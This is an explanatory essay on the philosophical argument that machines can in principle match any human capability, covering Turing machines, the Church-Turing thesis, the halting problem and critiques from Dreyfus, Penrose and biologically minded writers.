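# Is intelligence algorithmic? The two-branch argument that machines can match any human capability

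## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The two-branch argument concludes that machines can match any human capability. Either some algorithm can produce the capability or none can. An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that someone could follow step by step without insight. If an algorithm can produce the capability, a computer with enough time and memory can run that algorithm and so have the capability too. If none can, humans must get the capability from some other kind of process. Since humans are physical things, engineers might build a machine that uses the same process.

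Proving theorems is a good test case because logicians know a great deal about which parts of it are mechanical. A mathematician studies a statement about numbers and writes a proof that other mathematicians can check. Some list of rules, however long, might produce the same proofs, and a computer could then follow it. If no such list exists, the mathematician relies on something in the brain that rule-following cannot reproduce, and engineers would have to build that into a machine.

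The argument has no settled name or single canonical source. Its parts come from the mathematics of the 1930s, later claims about what computers can simulate, and philosophers defending the possibility of artificial intelligence. Most of these philosophers rely much more on one branch than the other.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

The argument needs a stricter sense of "algorithm" than the everyday one, which now covers almost any software. Logicians worked out the stricter sense before electronic computers existed. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for what logicians call an effective method. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. Anyone who carries them out without error gets the result after a finite number of steps. A person could, at least in principle, do the work with only paper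 and pencil. The work requires no insight or ingenuity.

The encyclopedia's example is the truth table, which tests whether a formula that joins simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not" is true no matter which of those sentences are true. The method is to list every combination of true and false and check the formula against each one. A clerk could do this without knowing what the formula means. But each extra sentence doubles the number of rows, so ten sentences need 1,024 rows and a hundred need more than 10<sup>30</sup>. The method still applies to a formula that long, but nobody could finish carrying it out.

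In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing put an exact definition in place of this informal one. "Computers" at that time were people who did calculations for a living, and Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled a machine on such a person. The machine has a paper tape, as long as it needs, divided into squares. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. A fixed table lists, for each condition and each symbol under the scanner, what happens next: the machine may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and pass into another condition. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and it needs four conditions. In the first the machine prints 0 and moves right; in the second it only moves right; in the third it prints 1 and moves right; in the fourth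 it moves right again and returns to the first. (The gaps leave room for rough work, which this machine happens not to need.)

Turing argued from the limits of human calculators that so simple a machine can do any calculation a person can. A person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, which is why we have to count the digits to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999. He also argued that only finitely many states of mind matter to a calculation, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. He gave a second version of the argument for readers who disliked talk of states of mind. A person can always stop, leave a note explaining how to go on, and come back later. Someone who did only one step at a sitting would need only the note and the symbols on the paper, and a machine can work from those as well as a person can.

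A machine's table is a string of symbols, so Turing could devise a code that turns any table into a whole number. The table for the machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s, for example, becomes a 47-digit number beginning 31332531. Since one machine's description can be written on another machine's tape, he could also design a universal machine that, given the description of any other machine, prints whatever that machine would print. Laptops and phones are physical versions of this universal machine, as the computer scientist William Rapaport explains in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), and installing an app corresponds to writing a new description on the tape. A real laptop has limited memory, unlike the universal machine, but otherwise it can run any algorithm.

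The remaining term is "computable". A function pairs every input with exactly one output, such as each number with its square, or each formula with "yes" or "no" according to whether it passes the truth-table test. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, produces the right output in a finite number of steps, however many. Many functions are not computable. Every Turing machine has a code number, so all the machines can be listed in order, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no list can contain all the real numbers. There are therefore real numbers with endless decimals whose digits no Turing machine can generate, and the function that takes n and gives the nth digit of such a number is not computable.

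Modern neural networks are also algorithmic, even though no programmer writes the rules by which they recognise a face or continue a sentence. Training changes the numbers in the program, but the steps remain arithmetic that a clerk with enough paper could carry out. Pineda (2019) thinks that Turing's model misses a good deal about natural minds, but in *The Mode of Computing* he still classes neural networks as Turing machines, because in practice they run as ordinary programs on digital computers.

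### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by following exact rules. It connects an everyday idea, following exact rules, to a mathematical definition. The American logician Alonzo Church had made an equivalent claim a little earlier using the lambda calculus, a formal system in which one calculates by repeatedly substituting symbols. Although the lambda calculus looks nothing like a machine with a tape, Turing quickly proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions, and other definitions that logicians proposed turned out to agree as well. The logician Kurt Gödel, whom Church had failed to persuade, accepted the thesis after seeing Turing's analysis.

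No proof of the Church-Turing thesis has been generally accepted. Turing himself thought that every argument for it must ultimately appeal to intuition. Some logicians have since offered proofs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any such proof would have to establish with mathematical certainty that Turing's description of a calculating person was correct. The lack of an accepted proof seems to be a minor problem for the two-branch argument, because the agreement between such different definitions of computability is strong evidence for the thesis, and few people who doubt that machines can think base their doubts on this point.

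The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can compute with paper and pencil, but writers on artificial intelligence often stretch it to cover brains, physical systems in general and every possible machine. The mathematician Richard Elwes, in the blog post *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, states it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever is computable "by any means whatsoever". The philosopher John Searle, a critic of claims that computers think, wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The encyclopedia points out that this does not follow. Church, Turing and the others were all analysing how people follow rules, so the agreement between their analyses is evidence only about that. The claim that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as desired is called the physical Church-Turing thesis.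 The physicist David Deutsch put forward a version of it in 1985, and whether it is true depends on the laws of physics.

### A task that no algorithm performs

Cantor's counting argument shows that uncomputable functions exist but doesn't give a specific example. The halting problem is one. A program either finishes or runs for ever, and the problem is to tell which, for any program and any input. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year may be stuck in a loop or a minute from finishing.

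Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the problem. Given the text of any program and any input for it, H always finishes and prints the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs for ever". We can then build another program, Q, that contains H and takes the text of any program P as its input. Q first runs H to find out whether P would halt when given its own text as input. Q then does the opposite of what P would do, going into an endless loop if the verdict is "halts" and stopping at once if it is "runs for ever".

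Q then receives its own text as input. If Q halts on that input, H prints "halts", so Q loops for ever. If Q does not halt, H prints "runs for ever", so Q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so Q cannot exist. But anyone who had H could write Q in a few lines, so H cannot exist either.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) gives the proof in much this form. It also examines the question in its title, because textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. Turing proved a related result there. His machines were meant to print digits for ever, and he called a machine "circular" if it printed only finitely many. He showed that no machine can determine whether any given machine is circular. *The origins of the halting problem*, by Salvador Lucas, traces the problem's name, and apparently its first statement, to a 1958 book by the logician Martin Davis.

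A working H could have settled many famous conjectures. *On Turing machines* (2022) uses the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number greater than 2. A program could search for a counterexample and stop if it found one. If H were run on that program and its output were "runs for ever", the theorem would be true.

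The result rules out only a single program that can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. As Rapaport stresses, one can still write a checker that works for a particular program, or for a large class of them. The result is also about Turing machines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading it as proof that no machine of any sort could do the job. Most importantly, it doesn't cover human beings. People can often see that a given program will loop forever, but nobody has shown that a person could do this for every program, so the halting problem, though not computable, is not known to be something humans can solve either.

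Theorem proving falls on both sides of this line, depending on what one means by it. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a method for determining whether any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* quotes Turing's version, which calls for a machine that will "eventually say" whether a formula is provable. Church and Turing each showed that no such machine exists. But Turing observed in the same paper that a machine can be built to find all the provable formulae. Because the rules of the system are mechanical, the machine can generate every possible proof in order of length, and any formula that has a proof will eventually appear. If a formula has no proof, the machine never reaches a point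 where it can stop and report that no proof exists.

An algorithm can find a proof of any statement that has one, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Mathematicians' work looks far more like the first task, since they find some proofs after much effort and leave other questions open for centuries. They also invent concepts, choose which statements are worth proving and occasionally adopt new axioms, none of which Turing's machine for listing proofs does. Some philosophers argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians see truths that no algorithm could reach. Unless such an argument succeeds, the uncomputability of the halting problem gives no reason to place mathematical ability on the non-computable branch.

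### The premises

With these ideas in hand the argument takes five lines.

1. Every human capability is either computable or not computable.
2. If it is computable, a computer with enough time and memory can have it.
3. If it is not computable, human beings have it through some process other than the carrying out of an algorithm.
4. That process is physical, and someone could build it into a machine.
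5. So machines can have any human capability.

The argument is a valid proof by cases, so anyone who accepts lines 1 to 4 has to accept line 5. Elwes comes close to it from the opposite direction, by asking what someone who denies that the human mind is computable must believe. He finds three options. The mind might need an extra metaphysical ingredient, it might be a hypercomputer (a device that computes what no Turing machine can), or it might depend in an essential way on randomness. He considers all three less likely than plain computability. He does not ask whether people could build a non-computable process. Line 4 of the two-branch argument adds an answer to that question, and the non-computable branch depends mostly on it.

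Rapaport deals almost entirely with the computable branch. He regards artificial intelligence as the part of computer science that studies how much of cognition, if any, algorithms can reproduce. On this view, the field succeeds one aspect of thinking at a time, and he thinks it has already partly succeeded. He also distinguishes "computable" from "computed". Cognition is computable if some algorithm can reach the same results, even if the brain is not a computer and works nothing like a program.

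The distinction matters in mathematics. The philosopher Aaron Sloman has argued that digital computers cannot replicate the spatial reasoning behind ancient geometry. In one example, he asks what happens to the number of corners, edges and faces of a solid when you slice off one corner, and how you know. Most people answer by picturing the cut. Rapaport replies that a computer need not picture anything if it can reach the same result another way. That seems right if the capability is getting the answer and justifying it, but it would not satisfy someone who cares about the picturing for its own sake.

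Rapaport's main argument is more modest than line 5. He argues that only a mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. No proposed proof has been accepted the way the halting result has, so he sees no reason to believe that artificial intelligence will fail, with a possible exception for conscious experience. But he also holds that cognition is too informal a notion for anyone to prove it uncomputable without first making it precise. If so, there would be no such proof to find even if cognition were uncomputable, and the lack of one is weak evidence that it is computable. The two-branch argument avoids this difficulty because it does not need cognition to be computable. Rapaport himself notes that machines built on analog or other non-digital principles might succeed where digital computation failed, but he sets this aside as a different question from his.

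### Where the disagreements lie

Line 1 looks like a truth of logic, similar to "every whole number is even or not even". Nobody is likely to reject it outright, but people dispute the meaning of the words in it and in the lines that follow.

"Capability" is the most troublesome term. Computability is a property of functions, so someone has to choose which inputs and outputs define a capability, and that choice can settle the answer, as the two readings of "proving theorems" show. A second question is whether a capability includes anything beyond performance. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, an analysis of whether machines will come to exceed human intelligence, stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, and treats consciousness and understanding separately. His reason is practical. Systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will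 transform the world whether or not they are conscious or understand anything. The same stipulation suits the two-branch argument. On that reading, a machine proves theorems if it reliably produces correct proofs, and a critic who replies that the machine does not understand them has raised a different issue.

The word "any" in line 5 is also slightly ambiguous. The line could mean that for each human capability there is some machine that has it, or that one machine has them all. Strictly, the premises establish only the first, weaker reading. On the computable branch, we can easily get from the weaker reading to the stronger one, because a universal machine can run any number of programs, and knowing when to use each is another capability to which the argument applies. A machine that also needed several exotic physical processes would be harder to build, but it is not obvious why it should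 be impossible.

"Computable" here means computable by a Turing machine, but some writers want a broader definition. Pineda argues that brains perform a natural kind of computing that Turing machines cannot fully capture, since in a brain the same thing both manipulates and interprets the symbols. If "computable" included whatever brains do, nearly everything would move to the first branch, but line 2 would no longer be obvious, because "a computer" could no longer mean an ordinary desktop computer. Line 2 would then need as much support as line 4 does now.

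"Enough" can also mean an impractically large amount. Turing's definition sets no limit on the number of steps, so line 2 is close to true by definition but doesn't show that a machine with limited resources could do the work. Line 4 claims both that the process is physical and that engineers could reproduce it outside a living body. A dualist, who thinks that the mind is not physical, denies the first claim. Someone else may accept the first and doubt the second. The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known defender of the non-computable branch, holds that the brain uses non-algorithmic quantum processes. Chalmers answers that an artificial system might use them too.

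### Four conclusions that people run together

"Machines can have any human capability" has at least four readings, and the argument supports them very unequally.

The weakest reading is that it is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature prevents it, given unlimited time and memory. This is the reading that lines 1 to 4 support.

A stronger reading is that it is feasible, meaning possible with resources that someone could actually have. Perfect chess, for example, is possible in principle. An algorithm could map out every move and reply to the end of every game, then work backwards. But as Rapaport notes, the full map would need more space and time than the universe contains. Computers still play superb chess because they run other algorithms that look for good moves instead of perfect ones. Proving that a computable method exists therefore doesn't show that it is feasible, and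 when it isn't, a less demanding method may still be good enough. Turing's machine that lists every proof is also possible in principle but impractical for doing mathematics.

A different way to strengthen the conclusion is to claim that people can find the algorithm or other process. Its existence does not guarantee this, even when resources are no obstacle. For any unsolved conjecture with a yes-or-no answer, either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer instantly, but nobody knows which until someone settles the conjecture. In 2010, Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was this kind of ignorance, not a shortage of computing power. In his view, no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

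The argument does not establish that machines will match any human capability soon, which is the boldest reading of it. People with similar views about what is possible have given very different dates, and Chalmers collects some of their forecasts. The statistician I. J. Good, in 1965, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, predicted in 1996 that runaway machine intelligence would arrive by 2021, and later disowned the estimate. Chalmers himself said in 2010 that human-level artificial intelligence within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His own case for eventual human-level machines rests on emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. It holds only if nothing stops people from using their abilities,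 such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent the research.

Elwes thinks that the mind is probably computable, but not that we are close to reverse-engineering the brain. In the same post, he compares talk of doing so to a toddler planning a crewed mission to Mars.

### What the argument does for the case about AI risk

Concern about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence depends especially on how wide a range of tasks machines will be able to do. Machines have long outdone people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, holds that a further set of profound issues arises only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board. Chalmers writes that if such machines then designed better ones, the results might include cures for all known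 diseases and an end to poverty, but also an arms race of warring machines and the end of the human race.

An old way to dismiss the worry is to name something that machines will never do. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that it was customary to offer listeners some comfort of this kind, but that he could offer none because he did not believe any such bounds could be set. The two-branch argument gives a reason for refusing this comfort. Anyone who claims that no machine could ever prove a deep theorem, run a company or deceive a skilled negotiator has to say where the argument fails. They may hold that the ability is not physical, or that it is physical but nobody could build it into anything except a human being. They may instead retreat to the claim that it would take too much time or memory, which is a claim about feasibility and needs evidence about the resources required. Pointing out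 that the ability is subtle, intuitive or poorly understood is not enough, because the argument does not depend on the ability being simple or understood.

This rules out one reply but not several others. The argument gives no date or probability, and it has no bearing on what a capable machine would be inclined to do or whether people could control it. It also concerns only matching human capabilities, while the most alarming scenarios involve superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans across most kinds of thinking. Someone who expects progress to stall for a century, or who expects very capable machines to be easy to manage, can accept all five lines without contradicting themselves.

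## Do the two branches cover every case?

Line 1 of the argument is always true of mathematical functions, because each one is either computable or not. It is less clearly true of human capabilities. A Turing machine that computes a function starts with the whole input on its tape, works on separate symbols, and stops when it has the single correct answer. Driving home or consoling a friend doesn't obviously fit that description, so several writers have proposed processes that seem to belong to neither branch. Other people resist the choice because they have a narrower idea of an algorithm.

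### Three senses of "algorithm"

*AI is not enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that machines will always depend on something non-algorithmic, since an algorithm cannot have selected the first algorithm. The comments are more useful here than the post because they show how differently people use the word "algorithm". One commenter distinguishes a technique that provably accomplishes a stated task from any describable process that sometimes finishes. Another adds the sense most common in mathematics, a deterministic process that always finishes and yields an output, which amounts to a computable function.

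Long division is an algorithm in all three senses. A spam filter is a program, but nobody can prove that it catches all spam, so it is not a guaranteed method for doing so. It still computes a function, which pairs each message with the filter's verdict. Whether a program counts as a guaranteed method also depends partly on what people know. As the first commenter points out, unintelligible code becomes a guaranteed method once somebody works out what it does and why it works.

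In *Review of The Emperor's New Mind*, the philosopher Dennett (1989) responds to the book's argument that no algorithm, or at least no practical one, could produce mathematical insight. He thought that Penrose, the book's author, had confused algorithms in general with methods guaranteed to succeed. Dennett gave the example of chess programs, which win very reliably even though there is probably no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate. They still owe their success to algorithms for playing legal chess, some of which happen to win nearly all the time.

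The same gap appears if we replace the chess program with a mathematician. Even if no algorithm can recognise every mathematical truth, a mathematician's brain might still run an algorithm for something else. Dennett suggests an algorithm for trying to stay alive, which indirectly became very good, though not perfect, at recognising food, enemies and good arguments, including mathematical ones. He offers this as a possibility that Penrose overlooked, and it doesn't show that brains work this way. But the lack of a guaranteed method leaves open whether they run an algorithm.

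After Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many commentators insisted that the computer's brute-force search was nothing like what Kasparov did. Dennett disagreed, writing in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review) that Kasparov's brain is, so far as we know, also a massively parallel search engine, with excellent shortcuts for avoiding unlikely lines of play. He may be right, but the two-branch argument doesn't depend on it, because a computer can match a capability by a completely different method.

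A LessWrong commenter accuses the post's author of using "algorithm" in two senses at once, wide enough to include everything a computer could do but narrow enough to exclude anything people do that doesn't look like rule-following. Defining the word that way assumes the conclusion that people can do more than computers. Line 1 avoids this problem if "computable" keeps its mathematical sense throughout, but then each capability needs a suitable function to represent it. The supposed third options mostly challenge that step.

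### Randomness

Another commenter in the same exchange proposes that everything in the universe is an algorithm with elements of randomness. Randomness does seem to add something, because a process that includes chance can respond differently to the same input, which no function can do.

Randomness adds no new computable functions. Suppose a machine that tosses fair coins gives the right answer more than half the time, whatever the input. A machine without coins can find that answer by trying every possible sequence of tosses, starting with the shortest. It adds up the probability of the sequences that lead to each answer until one answer's total passes one half, and that answer is the right one. The method is slow, because each extra toss doubles the number of sequences, but it always finishes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes more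 generally that the set of computable functions stays the same whether the machine is deterministic or nondeterministic, classical or quantum, and that these choices affect only the running time.

The coins have to be fair, or at least have a bias that some machine could calculate. If a coin's chance of landing heads were an uncomputable number, someone could estimate more and more of its digits by tossing it long enough. A process that relied on that bias would belong on the non-computable branch.

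An endless sequence of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be one that no Turing machine would print, but producing it is hardly a capability, because no sequence is more correct than any other. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a program that takes two single-digit numbers and prints a random number from 0 to 18. It gives the correct sum about one time in nineteen, and nobody would say that it can add. If unpredictability does help people, perhaps by leading them to try a new approach when they are stuck on a proof, an engineer can attach a source of random numbers to a computer.

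### Continuous quantities

A Turing machine reads separate symbols, whereas the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies smoothly. A quantity that can take any value between 0 and 1 could in theory carry infinitely many digits, and most numbers in that range are uncomputable. If the brain used all those digits, it might do something that no Turing machine could.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, calculated how many digits a physical object could really store. They imagined a slider on a track one metre long, whose position represents the number. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely the slider can have both a position and a speed, so a more exact position drifts away sooner. It must last at least long enough for light to reach the slider and come back, since no measurement of the distance could be quicker. Putting these limits together gives

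(Δx)<sup>2</sup> > 2xh / 4πmc

where Δx is the uncertainty in the position, x the length of the track, h Planck's constant, m the slider's mass and c the speed of light. For a slider of one kilogram, the uncertainty comes to about 6 × 10<sup>−22</sup> metres, which allows about 70 binary digits. Each further digit requires four times the mass. At that rate, a 90-digit slider would weigh about a trillion kilograms, while a digital computer would need only 20 more cells of memory.

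The calculation covers only one clunky device, although Cockshott and Michaelson expect electric charge to meet similar obstacles. Nerve cells are warm and noisy, so they probably hold far fewer reliable digits than the slider. If a process depends on only a limited number of digits, a Turing machine can write them all down. The physical laws behind the process might still be uncomputable, but that would put it on the second branch, not outside both.

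### Planets and soap bubbles

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of artificial intelligence, doubted that the brain needs to compute at all. He thought it as absurd to say that the brain must go through a series of operations when it takes in a visual texture as to say that planets must solve differential equations to stay in orbit (quoted in Topper, 2023, *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*). Similarly, a soap film stretched across a wire frame pulls itself into a shape with a small surface area without doing any calculus.

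Topper thinks that planets and bubbles may compute after all. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to predict the movements of heavenly bodies, clearly computed. Topper imagines replacing the gears little by little with masses that move under gravity, until the device is a copy of the solar system, and sees no point at which it would stop computing. This is a good reason to think that the boundary is vague, but it doesn't show that the planets compute, because gradual change can connect very different things. Topper also reports Aaronson's point that when the smallest possible surface is very hard to calculate, a bubble's film often misses it and settles into a shape that is only better than similar ones. Bubbles therefore don't seem to be an easy way to solve hard problems.

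Rapaport distinguishes between "computable" and "computed". An astronomer's computer can work out where a planet will be whether or not the planet itself computes. Likewise, to put a capability on the non-computable branch, Dreyfus would have to show that no computation gets the same results as the brain.

A correct description is not always a substitute for the thing it describes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), a critique of computational theories of consciousness, observes that a weather model can forecast a storm without being one. How much this matters depends on the capability. A simulated stomach digests no food, but if a simulated mathematician writes a valid proof, other mathematicians can read and use it. For capabilities whose product is information, such as a chess move, a translation or a diagnosis, a computer that gets the right result has done the job.

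### Interaction with the world

Turing's 1936 machine takes in nothing new after it starts, while someone driving home constantly takes in new information, some of which depends on what they have just done. The computer scientist Peter Wegner used this difference to argue for years that Turing machines do not capture all computing. In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin argue that machines that exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings are more powerful than Turing machines.

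Cockshott and Michaelson had already answered an earlier version of the claim with a simple experiment. Suppose people teach a computer by typing to it, and a paper tape records every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, the tape is fed to an identical machine with the same starting program. The second machine will pass through the same states and print the same outputs, even though it received its whole input in advance. Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to make a standard Turing machine keep going between inputs. Wherever the program would halt, it instead returns to its starting state, with its working notes still on the tape.

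The recording exists only afterwards, so it can't help a driver who has to brake now. But we can represent a live exchange by a different kind of function, one that takes everything that has happened so far and returns what to do next. Aaronson treats conversation this way, as a function from the history of the exchange to the next reply. Like any other function, it is either computable or not. If it is computable, an ordinary computer can apply it again each time the history grows.

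Wegner's view has some basis. Cockshott and Michaelson accept that an isolated program can never output more information than its instructions contain, whereas one connected to the outside world can keep acquiring more. Much of the skill a task requires can also come from outside. Someone who knows no chess can play two masters at once, copying each one's moves onto the other's board, and be sure of an even score. A computer could copy the moves just as well. If interaction let people do more than a Turing machine can, it would do the same for any laptop with a keyboard, so it is no reason to think that people have a capability that computers must lack.

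### Answers that never become final

We normally expect a procedure to give its answer and stop. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, the philosopher and logician Putnam (1965) dropped that requirement and considered procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer is always correct, but nothing indicates that it is the last.

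By this standard, a simple procedure solves the halting problem. It takes a program and its input, prints "runs for ever", and then runs the program. If the program ever stops, the procedure prints "halts". The last answer printed is always correct, because "halts" is printed only if the program stops, and "runs for ever" stands otherwise.

In Putnam's definition, a computable function f(x, y) gives the current answer to question x at stage y, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For every x, the value must eventually settle at the correct answer as y increases. Putnam proved that these procedures can settle exactly the questions that an ordinary machine could decide if it also had access to correct answers to the halting problem. That goes well beyond the computable, but no such procedure can settle, for every program, whether that program halts on all possible inputs. Putnam also looked at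 procedures with a fixed limit on the number of changes, like the one above, which changes its answer at most once. These settle fewer questions, namely those built with "and", "or" and "not" from simpler questions for which a machine can eventually confirm any "yes" answer.

However, nobody can ever rely on the answer "runs for ever". Putnam called such methods "empirical", and science does look similar, since a researcher who holds the correct theory may never be certain that no later observation will overturn it. Human thinking may well work like this, but an ordinary computer can carry out every step of the procedure. Only the standard of success has changed. If a mathematician gets credit for eventually settling on the truth without knowing that the matter is settled, a fair comparison has to give a computer the same credit.

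### Skill without rules

Dreyfus's better-known objection concerns expertise. In his account, beginners follow rules, but experienced drivers and chess players see what a situation calls for and respond without consulting rules. *AI is not enough* makes a similar point about making a cup of tea, which you can do even though you have no precise step-by-step method for it.

A commenter replies that this shows only that people cannot observe their own algorithms by introspection. The reply removes a piece of evidence against the computable branch but adds none for it, and the post's author objects that the commenter has assumed that an algorithm exists. The commenter separately believes that one exists because an accurate simulation of the brain's nerve cells seems possible. Such a simulation would follow rules about nerve cells rather than rules about tea.

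Neural networks show the same difference. They recognise faces through mechanical arithmetic, although nobody has written rules for doing so. Dreyfus's objection was much stronger against the artificial intelligence of his day, when researchers tried to write out expert knowledge as explicit rules. Topper rejects his argument about planets but thinks that events confirmed his criticisms of that approach. Those criticisms count against only one way of programming computers, and a skill without explicit rules may still be computable.

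Some sceptics think the choice between algorithms and magic is unfair. In *Safe Space for Alt-Views*, a blog post for the *Communications of the ACM*, Hill complains that people who doubt that computers can do what we do are often accused of mysticism. Hill lists four possibilities: there may be an alternative other than magic; there may be no alternative except magic; what we now call magic may turn out to be rigorous and respectable in a form we cannot yet conceive; or the present approach may succeed without any alternative. Hill deliberately does not propose a particular alternative, and compares the situation to the discovery that some numbers are not ratios of whole numbers. The Pythagoreans condemned the idea, but later mathematicians accepted such numbers and called them irrational.

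It is reasonable to ask that "non-computable" not be taken to mean "mystical", and the two-branch argument already accepts this. Like "irrational", the word names whatever falls outside a well-defined class. Mathematicians accepted irrational numbers because they could prove that the square root of 2 is not a ratio of whole numbers, but nobody has an accepted proof that a human capability is non-computable.

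### Agency and life

A more recent group of critics starts from biology. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. Their central idea, relevance realization, is the ability to pick out what matters from the unlimited number of things an organism could attend to. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem before it can start. A living thing first has to turn its situation into one, and in their view no set of formal rules can fully capture how it does that. They conclude that the view of intelligence as a kind of computational optimization is "no longer tenable".

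In mathematics, this ability would include choosing which conjectures are worth a decade of work. That is certainly different from checking a proof, and nobody can write down a complete method for it. But as in Dennett's chess example, a program might choose well without a guaranteed method, or a definition of "promising" that covers every case. To rule this out, the critics would have to show that no program could choose as well as a mathematician, which is a much stronger claim than that relevance has no complete formal definition.

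Part of the biological case goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. An engineer makes a thermostat and gives it its purpose, whereas an organism makes and repairs its own working parts. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines it as every component that causes changes within a system being produced and maintained by other processes in the same system. Many of Rosen's followers think no algorithm could reproduce this circularity.

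The circle can be written as three equations:

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f)

Here A is the raw material, f is the metabolism that turns it into the product B, Φ is the process that repairs the metabolism, and β is the process that replaces Φ. To avoid needing another process to produce β, Rosen identified β with B, which makes the organisation circular. B is then both a product and something that acts on other parts. This looks paradoxical, but in the lambda calculus, the system Church used to define computability, functions routinely take functions as inputs, including themselves. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports that Mossio and colleagues wrote Rosen's equations in this form and found a lambda-calculus term that solves them. Circular organisation is therefore not enough to make a process uncomputable. The equations may leave out something Rosen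 thought essential, but then his defenders need to identify it.

Bishop and Nasuto also base their position, non-computational physicalism, on metabolism and self-organisation. It holds that consciousness depends on the right physical processes and not on abstract computation. Their argument is mainly about consciousness, which the two-branch argument sets aside by defining capabilities by performance. They also leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness, which brings them very close to line 4, where the non-computable process is physical and someone could build it into a machine. They therefore defend a version of the second branch and don't find a gap between the two.

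Other claims that intelligence is "not computational" don't concern computability. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) argues that general intelligence depends on evolutionary history, institutions and economic incentives as well as computational architecture, and that progress on architecture can't substitute for progress on the rest. That could be true even if every human capability were computable, just as a complete account of a bank's computers would not explain what money is.

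### The lookup table

Line 1 survives these challenges, but partly because "computable" covers so much. The last comment under *AI is not enough* complains that many participants use "algorithm" in a sense "so general as to be useless". *AI is not enough* had already noted the same problem. One can describe any event as a string of symbols and have an algorithm print the string.

A lookup table replaces calculation with memory. It is a stored list of the right response to every possible input up to some length. Šekrst and Skansi use the example of a child who multiplies 771 by 81. The child works through a procedure but recalls 7 times 8 from memory. A child who had memorised the product of every pair of numbers up to three digits could skip the procedure.

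Aaronson applies this to conversation. People usually decide that someone is conscious after a short exchange, so he sets a generous limit of 10<sup>20</sup> bits on the information that passes between two people before one of them decides. A table could list every possible history of a conversation within that limit, along with the reply that a particular person would give to each. If the person might give any of several replies, the table can list one of them, or all of them with their probabilities. The table is finite, so a computer with enough memory could use it. The person's conversational behaviour is therefore computable, whatever goes on in their head.

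Even a short conversation needs an absurdly large table. Take a conversation of 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words, written with 26 letters and a space. Each character has 27 possibilities, so the number of possible texts is

27<sup>6,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>8,588</sup>

If each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe could store one entry, together they would hold one part in 10<sup>8,508</sup> of the table. Nearly all the entries would be gibberish, and nobody could fill in the rest without already knowing what the person would say. None of this affects computability, which requires only that the table exist as a mathematical object.

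The same reasoning covers any bounded stretch of behaviour, including a whole human life, provided that finitely many symbols can record it accurately enough. It also covers every proof of up to a million pages. It applies whether a soul, a quantum process or ordinary chemistry produced the behaviour. The non-computable branch is therefore empty for bounded performance, and line 1 is true for a reason that has nothing to do with minds. A serious claim that a human capability is not computable has to be about something the table leaves out.

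One possibility is an ability with no upper limit, such as always being able to tell whether a program halts. No finite table can list the answer for every program, and a person who could always answer correctly would be doing something uncomputable. But no one lives long enough to display such an ability, so the claim has to be about what people could do with unlimited time and memory, and it isn't clear what evidence would settle that. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend a test of human conversation to arbitrary lengths, since human conversational capacity is finite.

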